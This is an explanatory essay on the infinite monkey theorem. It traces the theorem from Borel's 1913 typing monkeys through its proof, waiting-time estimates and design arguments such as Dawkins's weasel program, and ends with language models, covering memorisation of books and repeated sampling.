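# The infinite monkey theorem, from Borel's typing monkeys to language models

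## What did Borel say about typing monkeys, and what does the theorem prove?

According to the infinite monkey theorem, a monkey that presses typewriter keys at random forever will, with probability 1, type any given text, including the complete works of Shakespeare. The French mathematician Émile Borel introduced the "typing monkey" in 1913 as an imaginary device that picks each character at random, regardless of the ones before it. Since then people have used it to argue about whether order in nature needs a designer, whether a text needs an author, and whether the output of language models (programs that write by repeatedly choosing a likely next word or part of a word) means anything. These arguments tend to confuse how likely a process is to produce a text with whether the text means anything. Borel was writing about physics and was concerned only with likelihood.

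### Borel's monkeys

In *La mécanique statique et l'irréversibilité*, Borel (1913) imagines a million monkeys trained to strike typewriter keys at random. They work hard for ten hours a day on a million machines of various kinds, supervised by illiterate foremen. The foremen gather the typed sheets and bind them into volumes, without picking out the good pages, because they cannot read. After a year, the volumes contain exact copies of the books of every kind and language in the world's richest libraries.

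Popular quotations usually stop there, which makes the passage look like a forecast. The US National Center for Science Education (NCSE) ends its quotation there, and so does Kontoyiannis (2025) in *Shakespeare, Entropy and Educated Monkeys*. Borel had one more sentence, which Today I Found Out includes in the translation in *That Time Someone Actually Tested the Infinite Monkey Theorem* (2020). In it he compares the monkeys' success to a notable departure, even a very brief one, from the behaviour that statistical mechanics treats as most probable. Statistical mechanics is the branch of physics that explains heat and gases by the average behaviour of enormous numbers of molecules. Its laws are overwhelmingly likely to hold but not strictly necessary, and Borel used the library as an example of something that does not happen to show how unlikely an exception is.

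Borel returned to the monkeys in *Le calcul des probabilités et les sciences exactes* (1929), his lecture for the 1928 mathematical congress in Bologna. He borrows an example from the physicist James Jeans about water on a fire. Nobody can prove, as Euclid proved theorems, that the water will boil and not turn to ice; freezing is only extremely improbable. Borel uses the monkeys to show how improbable. Millions of them would be extremely unlikely to reproduce all the books in all the world's libraries, but nobody can call it absolutely impossible. He adds that the impossibilities in physical laws are of the same kind. He closes by advising his audience to remember Jeans's example and tell themselves that water on a fire never turns to ice.

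In the same lecture, Borel warns against confusing probability 1 with certainty, a distinction that matters for the theorem. In pure mathematics, a property can hold at every point of an interval except for a set of points with total length zero. A point picked at random then has the property with probability 1, but it could still be one of the exceptions. So a physicist may treat a minute chance as zero, while a mathematician has to remember that even an event of probability 0 need not be logically impossible.

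English readers mostly learned of the typing monkeys from the astronomer Arthur Eddington. In *The Nature of the Physical World*, Eddington (1928) imagined a vessel divided by a partition, with air on one side and a vacuum on the other. When a door in the partition opens, the air spreads through the whole vessel. The molecules might later all return to one half, but Eddington thought an army of monkeys was more likely to write every book in the British Museum. Bertrand Russell retold the example in *The Twilight of Science*.

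A rough calculation supports Eddington. A litre of air holds about 2.5 × 10^22 molecules, and each is as likely to be in one half as in the other. The odds against finding them all in a chosen half are 2^(2.5 × 10^22) to 1, a number with about 7.5 × 10^21 digits. The odds against typing ten million books of a million characters each at random on a 30-key typewriter have only about 1.5 × 10^13 digits. The American chemist Gilbert N. Lewis had made much the same point in *The Anatomy of Science* (1926). Today in Science History's *Typewriter Quotes* reproduces an extract in which Lewis credits Borel with the monkeys and says they are more likely to succeed than mixed oxygen and nitrogen are to separate by themselves.

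Some accounts date the monkeys to 1909 rather than 1913. Barrow (2005), in *Outer space*, gives the earlier year without naming a work, a few lines after misdating *Gulliver's Travels* (1726) to 1782. IP Glossary, a reference site on intellectual property, attributes the monkeys to a 1909 book on probability. Borel did publish such a book that year, *Eléments de la Théorie des Probabilités* (1909), which may explain the date, but neither account quotes from it. The 1913 article is the earliest source that anyone quotes, and NCSE traces the image to it. NCSE also corrects a more persistent error. In 1930 Jeans credited the monkeys to "Huxley", and later writers placed them in T. H. Huxley's debate on evolution at Oxford in 1860, before typewriters were in commercial production. Writers since antiquity had used letters thrown at random to make points about chance, but Borel seems to have introduced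 the typing monkeys.

### The theorem and its proof

Borel's army of monkeys typed for a year. The theorem sets no time limit, so a single typist is enough. MathWorld's *Infinite Monkey Theorem* assumes a keyboard with a finite number of keys, at least two. Each keystroke is independent of the others, and each key has a fixed, nonzero chance of being struck each time. These chances need not be equal, though in the standard version they are. Under these conditions, any finite text will appear "almost surely", meaning with probability 1.

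The proof is short. Suppose the text has L characters, and cut the endless typescript into consecutive blocks of L characters. The chance p that a block matches the text is the product of the chances of its characters. It may be minute, but it is greater than zero and it is the same for every block. A block therefore fails to match with chance 1 − p. Since the blocks share no keystrokes, they are independent, and the chance that the first n blocks all fail is

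(1 − p)^n.

Since 1 − p is less than 1, (1 − p)^n shrinks towards 0 as n grows. The chance that the text never appears is at most (1 − p)^n for every n, so it is 0.

If a monkey types at random on a typewriter with 50 equally likely keys, the chance that a block of six characters spells "banana" is (1/50)^6, or 1 in 15,625,000,000. The chance of no match is still above 0.9999 after a million blocks, but falls to about 0.53 after 10 billion and about 0.0017 after 100 billion. These figures slightly understate the monkey's chances, because "banana" can also begin in one block and finish in the next.

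The same argument shows that the word will almost surely appear infinitely many times. Earlier keystrokes have no effect on later ones, so after each copy the monkey is back where it started. The result also holds for all finite texts at once. They can be listed in a single numbered sequence, and the chance of missing any given one is 0. The chance of missing at least one is no more than the sum of these chances, which is also 0. With probability 1, then, one endless typescript contains every finite text, including *Hamlet* and texts nobody has written yet.

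The theorem says "almost surely" rather than "certainly" because the monkey could type G for ever. On 50 keys the chance that the first n characters are all G is (1/50)^n, which tends to 0 as n grows, so the endless string of Gs has probability 0. But every other endless string specified in advance also has probability 0, and the monkey has to type one of them. Probability 0 therefore cannot mean "impossible" here, so probability 1 cannot mean "logically guaranteed". Borel warned against this confusion in Bologna.

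### Possible events that may never happen

If independent trials are repeated without end, an event with the same nonzero chance in each will almost surely happen eventually. People often take the theorem for an instance of a broader principle, that whatever can happen will happen eventually, which is false without those conditions. Kontoyiannis opens with a version of the broader principle, "anything which is not impossible will certainly happen eventually", and then specifies repeated trials. Even with independent trials and a constant chance, "certainly" should be "almost surely".

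Suppose a mechanic adds a key to the typewriter after every attempt. The monkey starts with two keys, A and S, and keeps trying to type the word "as". At attempt n it has n + 1 keys, so its chance of success is 1/(n + 1)²: first 1/4, then 1/9, then 1/16. The chance that it fails every time is the endless product

(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16)…

Each factor has the form 1 − 1/k², which equals (k − 1)(k + 1)/k². Most terms cancel when the factors are multiplied, so the product of the first n factors is (n + 2)/(2(n + 1)). These products are 3/4, 2/3, 5/8 and so on, decreasing towards 1/2. The probability of never succeeding is therefore 1/2, even though success is possible at every attempt.

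The Borel–Cantelli lemmas show that the outcome depends on the sum of the chances. If the trials are independent and their chances add up to infinity, the event almost surely happens infinitely often. If the chances have a finite sum, it almost surely happens only finitely often, and perhaps not at all. For the ordinary typing monkey, the sum is p + p + p…, which grows without limit however small p is. For the monkey with the growing keyboard, the sum is finite, about 0.64.

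Independence matters just as much. A monkey could pick its first key at random from the 50 and then hold that key down for ever. Each position in its typescript, considered separately, would still have a 1 in 50 chance of being any given letter, but the monkey would have no chance of typing "banana".

### How long the wait is

The expected waiting time is the average number of keystrokes before a given text first appears. For a text of L characters on K equally likely keys, it is about K^L, because from the Lth keystroke on, each one completes a new run of L characters, and each run has a 1 in K^L chance of being the right one. For "banana" on 50 keys, the average is 15,625,000,000 keystrokes.

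A text whose ending repeats its beginning takes slightly longer to appear, on average. A coin shows why, since it works like a typewriter with two keys, H and T. The first H takes two tosses on average and the next T takes two more, so HT takes four. HH also begins with an average wait of two tosses for the first H. The next toss is either another H, which ends the wait, or a T, which restarts it. If the average wait is e, then e = 2 + 1 + e/2, so e = 6. In a long series of tosses HH and HT are equally common, but copies of HH bunch together (HHH contains two), which leaves longer gaps between the bunches. For ordinary prose the extra wait is negligible. Even in the worst case, a text that consists of one letter repeated, it adds only about 2% on a 50-key typewriter.

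In *A numerical evaluation of the Finite Monkeys Theorem* (2024), the Sydney researchers Woodcock and Falletta calculate what chimpanzees are likely to type in a finite time. They assume that each chimpanzee has a 30-key keyboard and presses one key every second for a working life of a billion seconds, or just over 30 years. They also assume that the world's chimpanzee population stays at its present level of about 200,000 until the heat death of the universe, which they place 10^100 years from now.

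| Text | Average keystrokes needed | Chance in one chimpanzee's life | Chance before the heat death, with all typing |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bananas" | 2.2 × 10^10 | about 0.05 | almost 1 |
| "I chimp, therefore I am" | 9.4 × 10^33 | about 10^−25 | almost 1 |
| *Curious George* (about 1,800 words) | about 10^15,155 | about 10^−15,146 | about 6.4 × 10^−15,043 |
| All of Shakespeare (about 885,000 words) | about 10^7,448,366 | about 10^−7,448,357 | about 6.4 × 10^−7,448,254 |

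The probability drops abruptly between the second and third rows. On these assumptions, the chimpanzees make about 6.4 × 10^112 keystrokes. Woodcock and Falletta show that the chance of no match after N keystrokes is roughly e^(−N/K^L). By this formula, a given text of 76 characters, about one line of type, has about a 97% chance of turning up before the universe ends. At 77 characters the chance is about 11%, and each further character divides it by roughly 30.

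Borel's million monkeys would do far worse. Typing one key a second for ten hours a day, they would make about 1.3 × 10^13 keystrokes in a year. On a 30-key typewriter, that gives them slightly less than an even chance of producing a particular nine-letter word. Kontoyiannis shows that an "educated monkey" that produces only statistically typical English can shorten the wait enormously. Even then, the wait for *Hamlet* would be too long to be practical.

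The finite and infinite results are compatible, although Woodcock and Falletta conclude that they "directly contradict" each other and class the theorem with Zeno's paradoxes. Both results come from the same expression, (1 − p)^n, which gives the probability that the text has not appeared. If n is much larger than 1/p, the expression is close to 0 and the text has very probably appeared. If n is much smaller than 1/p, it is close to 1 and the text has very probably not appeared. The theorem applies to a fixed text and unlimited time, whereas Woodcock and Falletta fix the time and then ask about the text. Any given text will very probably appear if the time is long enough, but any fixed time is too short for some texts.

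They are right, though, that the infinite result is a poor guide to what happens in a finite universe. The physicists Charles Kittel and Herbert Kroemer, whom Kontoyiannis quotes, called the probability of the monkeys typing *Hamlet* "zero in any operational sense", which is close to what Borel had meant.

### Trying it out

From July 2003, a website called the Monkey Shakespeare Simulator ran a growing population of virtual monkeys. Barrow reports that by January 2005 they had matched 24 characters of *Henry IV, Part 2* after 2,737,850 million billion billion billion monkey-years. To save computing power, the program drew random numbers to decide when a match had occurred and then printed the matching text. Barrow remarked that "it is just a matter of time". That is true, but on the 80-key keyboard he describes, going from 24 characters to 34 would take about 10^19 times as long.

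Lecturers and students from the University of Plymouth used an Arts Council grant, which The Independent put at £2,000, to leave a computer keyboard with six crested macaques at Paignton Zoo in Devon for about a month. The typescript was published in 2002 as *Notes Towards the Complete Works of Shakespeare*, by the macaques Elmo, Gum, Heather, Holly, Mistletoe and Rowan, though some accounts date the experiment to 2003, when the press reported it. It ran to five pages, mostly of the letter S, with a few As, Js, Ls and Ms towards the end. The lead male hit the keyboard with a stone, and other monkeys urinated on it.

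Amy Plowman, the zoo's scientific officer, told BBC News that the work had little scientific value except to show that the theory "is flawed", but five pages of typing could hardly have shown that. If those pages hold about 10,000 characters, even a random typist on 30 keys would have had only about a 30% chance of producing a particular three-letter word. Geoff Cox, who designed the test, was more accurate when he said in Futility Closet's *Once and for All* (2022) that the monkeys "aren't reducible to a random process". Their interest in the keyboard came and went, so no key had a fixed chance of being pressed. The keystrokes were not independent either. After an S, the next letter was very likely to be another S.

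The pages of S are evidence that the macaques weren't typing at random. If each keystroke were independent and all 30 keys were equally likely, the chance of twenty Ss in a row at a given place would be 1 in 3.5 × 10^29, the same as for any other sequence of twenty characters. A macaque leaning on the S key can produce twenty in a few seconds.

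## What do random letters show about design in nature?

Long before typewriters existed, philosophers used random letters to argue about whether nature has an intelligent maker. According to the design argument, it does, because the order in nature would not arise otherwise. Borel used his monkeys to make a point about physics, but other writers soon used them in this older dispute.

### From scattered letters to eternal dice

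The Argentine writer Borges wrote an early history of the idea in *La Biblioteca Total* (1939). He began with the Greek atomists Leucippus and Democritus, who thought the world formed when atoms came together by chance. Aristotle used letters to explain how atoms of the same stuff could make different things. A differs from N in shape, AN from NA in order, and Z from N in position.

In a second passage, in *Generation and Corruption*, Aristotle reports the atomists' view that changing a single constituent can make a thing look completely different, since tragedy and comedy "are both composed of the same letters". Two whole plays differ in far more than one letter, so West (1969), in *An Atomist Illustration in Aristotle*, suspected a copyist's error. He proposed that Aristotle had compared two words, *tragōidia* and *trygōidia* (Aristophanes' joking name for comedy). On either reading, Aristotle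 uses the letters to illustrate rearrangement and doesn't discuss the odds of producing a text by chance.

In Cicero's *On the Nature of the Gods*, a speaker says that anyone who thinks this beautiful world came from chance collisions of atoms may as well believe that countless copies of the 21 letters of the alphabet, thrown on the ground, might spell out the *Annals* of the poet Ennius. He doubts that chance could produce even a single verse. He is right for any number of throws that people could actually make. One surviving line of the *Annals*, "Moribus antiquis res stat Romana virisque", has 36 letters, so the odds against getting it from 36 random letters are about 4 × 10^47 to 1.

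Borges follows Cicero's image through Pascal to a minor essay by Jonathan Swift. Swift's better-known version is the writing machine in *Gulliver's Travels*. A professor at the academy of Lagado has filled a frame twenty feet square with wooden blocks that carry all the words of the language. Forty pupils turn iron handles to shuffle the blocks. Thirty-six of them then read the lines and dictate any three or four words that might make part of a sentence to the other four. The professor hopes to piece these fragments together into a complete body of arts and sciences. Swift was mocking the idea that ignorant people could write philosophy this way, but his pupils, unlike Borel's foremen, can read and select the promising fragments.

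Denis Diderot took up Cicero's argument in *Philosophical Thoughts* (1746). He quotes a professor who would as soon believe that the *Iliad* came from chance throws of letters as that the world came from chance throws of atoms. Diderot warns that this comparison would help an atheist, who would reply that a possible event should surprise nobody if there are enough throws to make up for how unlikely it is. Given enough throws, the atheist would bet on getting 100,000 sixes at once with 100,000 dice (an even bet would take about 10^77,815 throws). If matter has been moving for ever, the number of throws is infinite. In the translation reproduced by Waggish, the atheist concludes that "the hypothetical duration of chaos" is more astonishing than the birth of the universe. The atheist's view was not simply Diderot's own, since on the page before he argues for God's existence from the wing of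 a butterfly.

Fénelon had set out a version of the argument from endless motion a generation earlier, in *Another Objection of the Epicureans drawn from the Eternal Motion of Atoms*. In that version, eternal motion must produce every combination because it produces infinitely many. This doesn't follow, because an infinite set can leave things out, as the even numbers leave out every odd number. Diderot's dice avoid the mistake because each throw has the same small chance of success and no throw affects the next. With those conditions, the atheist has more or less stated the infinite monkey theorem, 167 years before Borel's monkeys.

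Unlike throws of dice, though, each arrangement of moving atoms develops out of the one before, so nothing guarantees that every arrangement has a fixed chance of coming up. The atheist also needs unlimited time, which he has only because his opponent grants that matter is eternal.

Even with unlimited throws, nobody has a quick way to reach a particular text. Borges illustrates this with a library borrowed from the German writer Kurd Lasswitz. It holds every possible combination of 25 symbols, so it includes a detailed history of the future, a faithful catalogue of the library, and a proof that the catalogue is wrong. For every sensible line there are millions of lines of nonsense, and generations of readers could search without finding one tolerable page.

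### The Huxley legend

Borges credits the monkeys to "Huxley", who supposedly said that half a dozen of them would type every book in the British Museum in a few eternities. Borges adds that one immortal monkey would be enough. He probably got the story, directly or indirectly, from Jeans's *The Mysterious Universe* (1930), which also has six monkeys and the British Museum. Jeans was unsure of his source, and the sentence that NCSE quotes from him begins "It was, I think, Huxley who said". He may have been half-remembering Eddington's monkeys of two years earlier, which "strum" on their typewriters as his do.

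In the legend that grew from this remark, T. H. Huxley, Darwin's most famous defender, uses the monkeys to argue against Bishop Samuel Wilberforce at Oxford in 1860, 14 years before Remington started selling typewriters. The creationist A. E. Wilder-Smith told it this way, and his version keeps the word "strum". The traditional account of the day is unreliable even without the monkeys. Smith's *The Huxley-Wilberforce ‘Debate’ on Evolution, 30 June 1860* reports that historians have widely regarded it as legend since at least the 1980s. The two men did clash, but during a discussion rather than a formal debate, and the press hardly covered it.

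The argument would also have been a strange one for Huxley to choose, because it makes evolution sound like blind luck with unlimited time, which is how opponents of evolution describe it.

### The argument against evolution

The modern version of Cicero's argument has four steps:

1. A living thing depends on long, precise sequences, such as the order of the amino acids in its proteins.
2. Random assembly is about as likely to produce these sequences as a monkey is to type *Hamlet*.
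3. Living things therefore did not arise by chance.
4. An intelligent designer therefore made them.

The American pastor John MacArthur claimed that the mutations needed to turn an amoeba into a tapeworm are as unlikely as a monkey typing Hamlet's soliloquy. The writer Arthur Koestler, who was not a biblical creationist, also compared neo-Darwinism to "the proverbial monkey at the typewriter".

Design proponent Russ White argues from intention rather than the odds. In Mind Matters' *Why can’t monkeys typing forever produce Shakespeare?*, he accepts that monkeys with infinite resources "should be able to" type Shakespeare, but says "we know — intuitively — that they will not", because communication requires an intention to communicate. This contradicts the theorem if it means that the letters will never appear. Whether the letters would communicate anything is a separate question, and the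 answer would not apply to biology, because haemoglobin, the protein that makes blood red, carries oxygen whether or not anyone meant it to.

Haemoglobin is also a standard example in the argument from odds. The biologist Richard Dawkins works through the arithmetic in *Accumulating small change*, a chapter of *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986). One of the molecule's four chains is 146 amino acids long, and living things commonly use 20 kinds of amino acid, so there are 20^146 possible chains, or about 10^190. That figure overstates the difficulty somewhat, because it counts only one chain as a success, and other animals have slightly different haemoglobins that also work. But Dawkins agrees that nobody should expect a haemoglobin molecule to form by luck.

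He objects to the third step. The calculation is for assembling the whole chain at random in one go, which is not part of Darwin's theory. "Chance" means random assembly in the second step, but in the third it covers every process without a designer.

### Dawkins's weasel

Dawkins wrote a small program to show how much difference this makes. Its target is a line from *Hamlet*, METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL, which has 28 characters including the spaces. The typewriter has 27 keys, 26 for the capital letters and one for the space. If the monkey types 28 characters at a time and starts afresh after every failure, each try has a (1/27)^28 chance of success, or about 1 in 10^40. Dawkins calls this single-step selection and estimated that his computer would need about 10^30 years to succeed that way.

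He contrasts it with cumulative selection, which keeps partial successes and varies them again. The program works as follows:

1. It generates a random string of 28 characters.
2. It makes many copies of the string, with occasional random errors.
3. It compares the copies with the target and picks the closest, however slight the resemblance.
4. It copies the winner in the same way, and repeats the process until a copy matches the target.

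In Dawkins's first run, the winner after 30 generations was METHINGS IT ISWLIKE B WECSEL, and the program reached the target in generation 43. Two more runs took 64 and 41 generations. The first run took about half an hour. When Dawkins rewrote the program in a faster language, it took 11 seconds.

The program examines many copies in each generation, so each generation counts as many tries. Dawkins does not give the number of copies, and Austringer's *The “Weasel” Saga*, which explains the program mathematically, calls it N. The number makes little difference to the comparison, because even with a million copies per generation, the longest run would have gone through 64 million strings, far fewer than 10^40.

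A simplified procedure, which is not the one Dawkins used, shows why keeping partial successes saves so much time. Suppose the monkey types 28 characters, keeps every correct one, and retypes only the wrong ones in the next round. After n rounds, the chance that a given character is still wrong is (26/27)^n. The chance that all 28 are right is therefore

(1 − (26/27)^n)^28.

This is about 5% after 60 rounds, 58% after 105 and over 98% after 200. The average is about 105 rounds, counting the first. In single-step typing, each extra character makes the wait 27 times as long, but here doubling the phrase to 56 characters adds only about 18 rounds.

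Dawkins's program does not lock correct letters in place, but a copy in which an error spoils one will usually lose to a better copy. Mind Matters' *Dawkins’ Dubious Double Weasel and the Combinatorial Cataclysm* (2022) describes the program differently again, as randomly reassigning one character at a time. If a program like that undid every change for the worse, it would need about 3,000 changes on average. All of these procedures are vastly faster than starting afresh on every attempt, though their speeds differ.

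Critics object that the program already contains the answer. It ranks WECSEL above gibberish only because Dawkins gave it WEASEL to compare with. Dawkins concedes the point in the same chapter, where he calls the model "misleading in important ways". He says that evolution has no distant target and that natural selection favours whatever survives and reproduces now. He then wrote a second program that breeds branching drawings from nine numerical "genes", with no target picture. It still needed an intelligent selector, since Dawkins chose by eye which drawings to breed.

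The objection has force against anyone who treats the weasel program as a simulation of evolution. The program gives a half-correct sentence a good score even if it would be useless to a reader, but in nature a half-built organ has to be of some use to the animal, or at least do little harm. If a structure were useless until complete, and none of its parts had any other use, selection could not build it gradually, and the one-step odds would apply again. Biologists have to work out whether a particular organ had useful intermediate stages, which can't be learned from a program that rewards resemblance to a sentence.

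The objection does not make the argument from odds sound, however. Dawkins needs only to show that cumulative selection and single-step chance have very different odds, so a tiny probability for one is no evidence about the other. He says cumulative selection requires things to produce offspring that resemble them, and their chances of surviving and reproducing must depend on their traits. Living things meet these conditions, but clouds do not, so a cloud that looks like a weasel is just a coincidence. The program does not explain how the first self-copying things arose, since cumulative selection cannot start without copying, and it does not show that evolution took any particular path.

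### Why low odds are not enough

Even if chance were the only alternative to design, the argument would still have a gap, which the philosopher Elliott Sober has done much to expose. An event refutes a hypothesis that ruled it out, but not one that merely made it very improbable. The first string that Dawkins's random typing program printed, WDLDMNLT DTJBKWIRZREZLMQCO P, was exactly as improbable as the weasel sentence, at about 1 in 10^40, yet random typing produced it.

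Sober argues in *Evidence and Evolution* (2008) that we have to compare hypotheses, and that an observation favours whichever one makes it more probable. This explains why we would suspect a human typist if the weasel sentence appeared on the first try. Suppose a person asked for a line of text has a one-in-a-billion chance of typing that one. The sentence is then about 10^31 times as probable with a human typist as with a monkey. The gibberish doesn't favour a human typist in this way, because people hardly ever type it on purpose.

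To make the same comparison for an eye, we would need to know how probable it is that a designer would make such an eye. We know a lot about what people write, but Sober argues that we have no independent evidence about the aims and abilities of the supposed designer of living things. A design proponent can assume a designer who wanted exactly this eye, which makes the eye certain. But a defender of natural selection could equally assume a history that leads to exactly this eye, and neither assumption is evidence.

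The mathematician William Dembski, a leading advocate of intelligent design, tried to infer design without comparing hypotheses in *The Design Inference* (1998). He would infer it when an event is extremely improbable under every relevant chance hypothesis and also fits a pattern that we could have specified independently. The weasel sentence fits such a pattern, unlike the gibberish. This improves on the bare argument from odds, but the pattern seems to matter only because an English speaker is much likelier than a monkey to produce it, which is a comparison of hypotheses. Dembski's method also requires us to rule out every relevant process that involves no designer, including cumulative selection, while the odds against a monkey typing *Hamlet* rule out only random assembly in one go.

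## How does a language model differ from a typing monkey?

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is usually a word or part of a word, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them. The model takes the text so far and calculates a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program then picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Only the pick is random. The probabilities come from a fixed calculation, so the same text gives the same probabilities, apart from tiny rounding differences between computers.

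A typing monkey and a language model both pick at random, but the monkey's probabilities never change. After "To be or not to", the standard monkey is as likely to type Q as B. A language model gives "be" a very high probability because training adjusted it to predict text in which "be" usually comes next.

A setting called the temperature controls how much room the pick leaves for chance. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose that only three tokens could follow "To be or not to", with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%:

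| Temperature | "be" | "do" | "banana" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 2 | 70% | 22% | 7% |
| 100 | 34% | 33% | 33% |

By convention, a temperature of 0 means that the program always picks the most likely token, so chance plays no part. A very high temperature makes all tokens almost equally likely, so the model types nearly at random, like the monkey, but in whole words and fragments instead of letters. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, mention this possibility but point out that nobody uses language models that way.

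### The educated monkey

Kontoyiannis's educated monkey types only typical English, so its waiting time depends on the entropy rate of English, which is the language's average unpredictability per character, measured in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit. A monkey with 27 equally likely keys (the letters and a space) produces about 4.75 bits per character. English has far fewer, because a reader can often guess the next letter.

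Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed that a source with an entropy rate of h bits per character has about 2^(hL) typical texts of L characters, each with a probability of about 2^(−hL). The educated monkey therefore needs about 2^(hL) keystrokes, on average, to produce a particular one.

Kontoyiannis uses an entropy rate of 0.863 bits per character, which other researchers estimated by compressing text with Mistral 7B, a small language model. If a model gives a text probability p, a program can store the text in about log₂(1/p) bits, so better predictions make smaller files. Dividing the number of bits by the number of characters gives an estimate of the entropy rate.

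At 0.863 bits, each extra character multiplies the wait by only about 1.8, compared with 27 for the ordinary monkey. "To be or not to be" has 18 characters, so the educated monkey needs about 47,000 keystrokes, which take about three hours at 52 words per minute, an average human speed. The ordinary monkey, typing day and night at the same speed, would need 4.2 × 10^17 years. For the whole of *Hamlet*, the educated monkey would need 10^42,277 years and the ordinary one 10^232,784.

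The three-hour figure is a rough estimate, because small changes in the entropy rate greatly change the wait. Shannon's 1951 estimates ranged from 0.6 to 1.3 bits, and a large 2019 repeat of his guessing experiment gave 1.22. The wait for "To be or not to be" would be about seven minutes at 0.6 bits and about 11 days at 1.22 bits.

The formula also gives the same wait for any two texts of the same length, whatever they say. Kontoyiannis gives a wait of 73,000 years for a line in *The Merry Wives of Windsor*, "Better three hours too soon than a minute too late", and the same for a line from the Spice Girls' "Wannabe", because both have 50 characters once he removes the punctuation. An entropy rate is an average over English, but an actual model may assign one of these lines a much higher probability than the other. A model that has memorised a line may produce it almost at once.

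### Memorised books

Cooper and colleagues wanted to know how often this happens with whole books, which matters in copyright lawsuits against AI companies. They tested 14 models with publicly available weights (the numbers set during training) on 200 books. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They multiplied the probabilities of the 50 correct tokens instead of generating thousands of continuations and counting the matches. They repeated the test every ten characters until the end of the book.

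The most striking results came from Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta had trained on a collection containing these books. About 43% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* lies in 50-token passages that the model reproduces with a probability of at least 50%. A 50% chance of reproducing 50 tokens requires a probability of about 98.6% for each correct token, on average. The model's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so choosing tokens uniformly at random would produce a given passage of that length about once in 10^255 attempts.

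As a control, Cooper and colleagues ran the test on *Great Big Beautiful Life*, a novel published after Meta had finished training the model. Apart from the copyright notice, which resembles those in many other books, the most likely of about 62,000 passages had a probability of roughly 1 in 10^16. The table compares these figures with the educated monkey's, assuming that 50 tokens make about 200 characters.

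| How the text is produced | Chance of a given 50-token passage |
|---|---|
| Uniform choice from 128,000 tokens | about 1 in 10^255 |
| Educated monkey, at 0.863 bits per character | about 1 in 10^52 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, best result on the unseen novel | about 1 in 10^16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, the most reliably memorised 43% of *Harry Potter* | at least 1 in 2 |

The figure in the third row is not typical for unseen text, because it is the best of many results and the model had at least 200 tokens of the novel to work from. *Harry Potter* is also not typical of the books in the study. Most models had memorised little or nothing of most books, and none could reproduce even 0.4% of Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim* in this way.

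Cooper and colleagues also recovered almost all of *Harry Potter* from the opening characters "Mr. and Mrs. D". They used beam search, a method that keeps several promising continuations at each step and finally takes the one with the highest overall probability. Beam search makes no random choices, so the result, unlike a monkey's typing, did not depend on luck. Their program had to supply chapter headings where the model would have stopped, but otherwise the model continued from its own earlier output. Compared word by word, the result scored 0.992 for similarity to the original, where 1 is a perfect match.

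### The monkey and the toothpick

In an appendix, Cooper and colleagues reject two popular pictures of language models. The first is the "monkey at the typewriter", which they call "a common trope", citing Borel for the image. In this picture, a model might produce any text by accident, so a copy of a book in its output would be no more remarkable than a monkey's *Hamlet*. They reply that a model's probabilities depend on its training and on the text so far, as the *Harry Potter* results show.

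In December 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen made fun of the idea that a chatbot contains the *New York Times*. He wrote that if you measure the right part of a toothpick and translate the length into binary and then English, you can find any message, including today's lead article. Cowen calls the choice of where to look "a prompt", and concludes that the newspaper should sue the toothpick company. On this view, a user with an elaborate enough prompt can get any text out of a model, so the output is no evidence of what the model contains.

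Cooper and colleagues answer that they could not extract many passages, even when they supplied up to 800 tokens of the preceding text. This doesn't fully answer the toothpick argument, because a user can paste an article into a chatbot and ask for it back. In that case the user has supplied the article, just as the person measuring the toothpick supplies the message by choosing where to measure. But the prompt "Mr. and Mrs. D" is far too short to contain a 304-page novel, so the rest of the novel must have come from the model.

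They also argue that some texts can never appear, even with unlimited attempts, and one of their reasons is sound. In their tests, the program picked only from the 40 most likely tokens at each step, so a text that needs any other token, even once, has a probability of zero. The infinite monkey theorem requires every key to have some chance of being pressed, and this cut-off breaks that condition.

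Their other reason is that computers round extremely small numbers down to zero. If a model chose uniformly among 32,000 tokens, the calculated probability of any particular 72-token text would be zero. But the program picks tokens one at a time and never needs to calculate that probability. Each token in the text would have a 1 in 32,000 chance of being picked, so the text could still appear.

Without a cut-off, a version of the theorem holds for language models, even though their choices are not independent. Each choice depends on a limited amount of earlier text, so there are only finitely many possible contexts. If every token has a nonzero chance in each context, there is a smallest such chance, ε. The next L tokens therefore have at least an ε^L chance of matching a given text of L tokens, whatever came before. The chance that n successive blocks of L tokens all fail to match is at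 most (1 − ε^L)^n, which shrinks to zero as n grows, as it does for the monkey, though the wait could still be absurdly long.

### Many attempts and a checker

The theorem becomes useful when each attempt has a reasonable chance of success. If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, 250 independent attempts have about a 92% chance of including a solution. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), whose title refers to the theorem, tested this on mathematics and programming problems. The researchers generated up to 10,000 independent answers to each problem and measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer.

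In one test, the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct had to repair real faults in software projects. It fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt each and 56% with 250 attempts each. The best system at the time fixed 43% with a single attempt. If every attempt had had a 15.9% chance of success on every fault, 250 attempts would have fixed practically all of them, so the model evidently had a very low chance, or none, of fixing many of the faults. Models from the Pythia family solved no problems in a set of programming contests, even with 10,000 attempts at each.

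A correct answer is useful only if somebody can find it. For the software faults, a program could run each repair against the project's tests. Brown and colleagues had no such checker for ordinary mathematics problems, so they tried taking the most common answer, or the one that a second model rated highest. With Llama 3 8B, the share of problems in a competition set with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.44% with 10,000. The share for which the best of these selection methods chose a correct answer rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. Borel's illiterate foremen would also have been unable to pick out the correct text, and they had far more pages to search.

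Coverage can overstate a model's ability, because Brown and colleagues counted a mathematics answer as correct if the final result was right, whatever the reasoning. The tiny model Pythia-160M went from 0.27% coverage to 57% with 10,000 attempts, but some of those successes may well have been lucky guesses, since a monkey typing numbers would also get some of the answers right.

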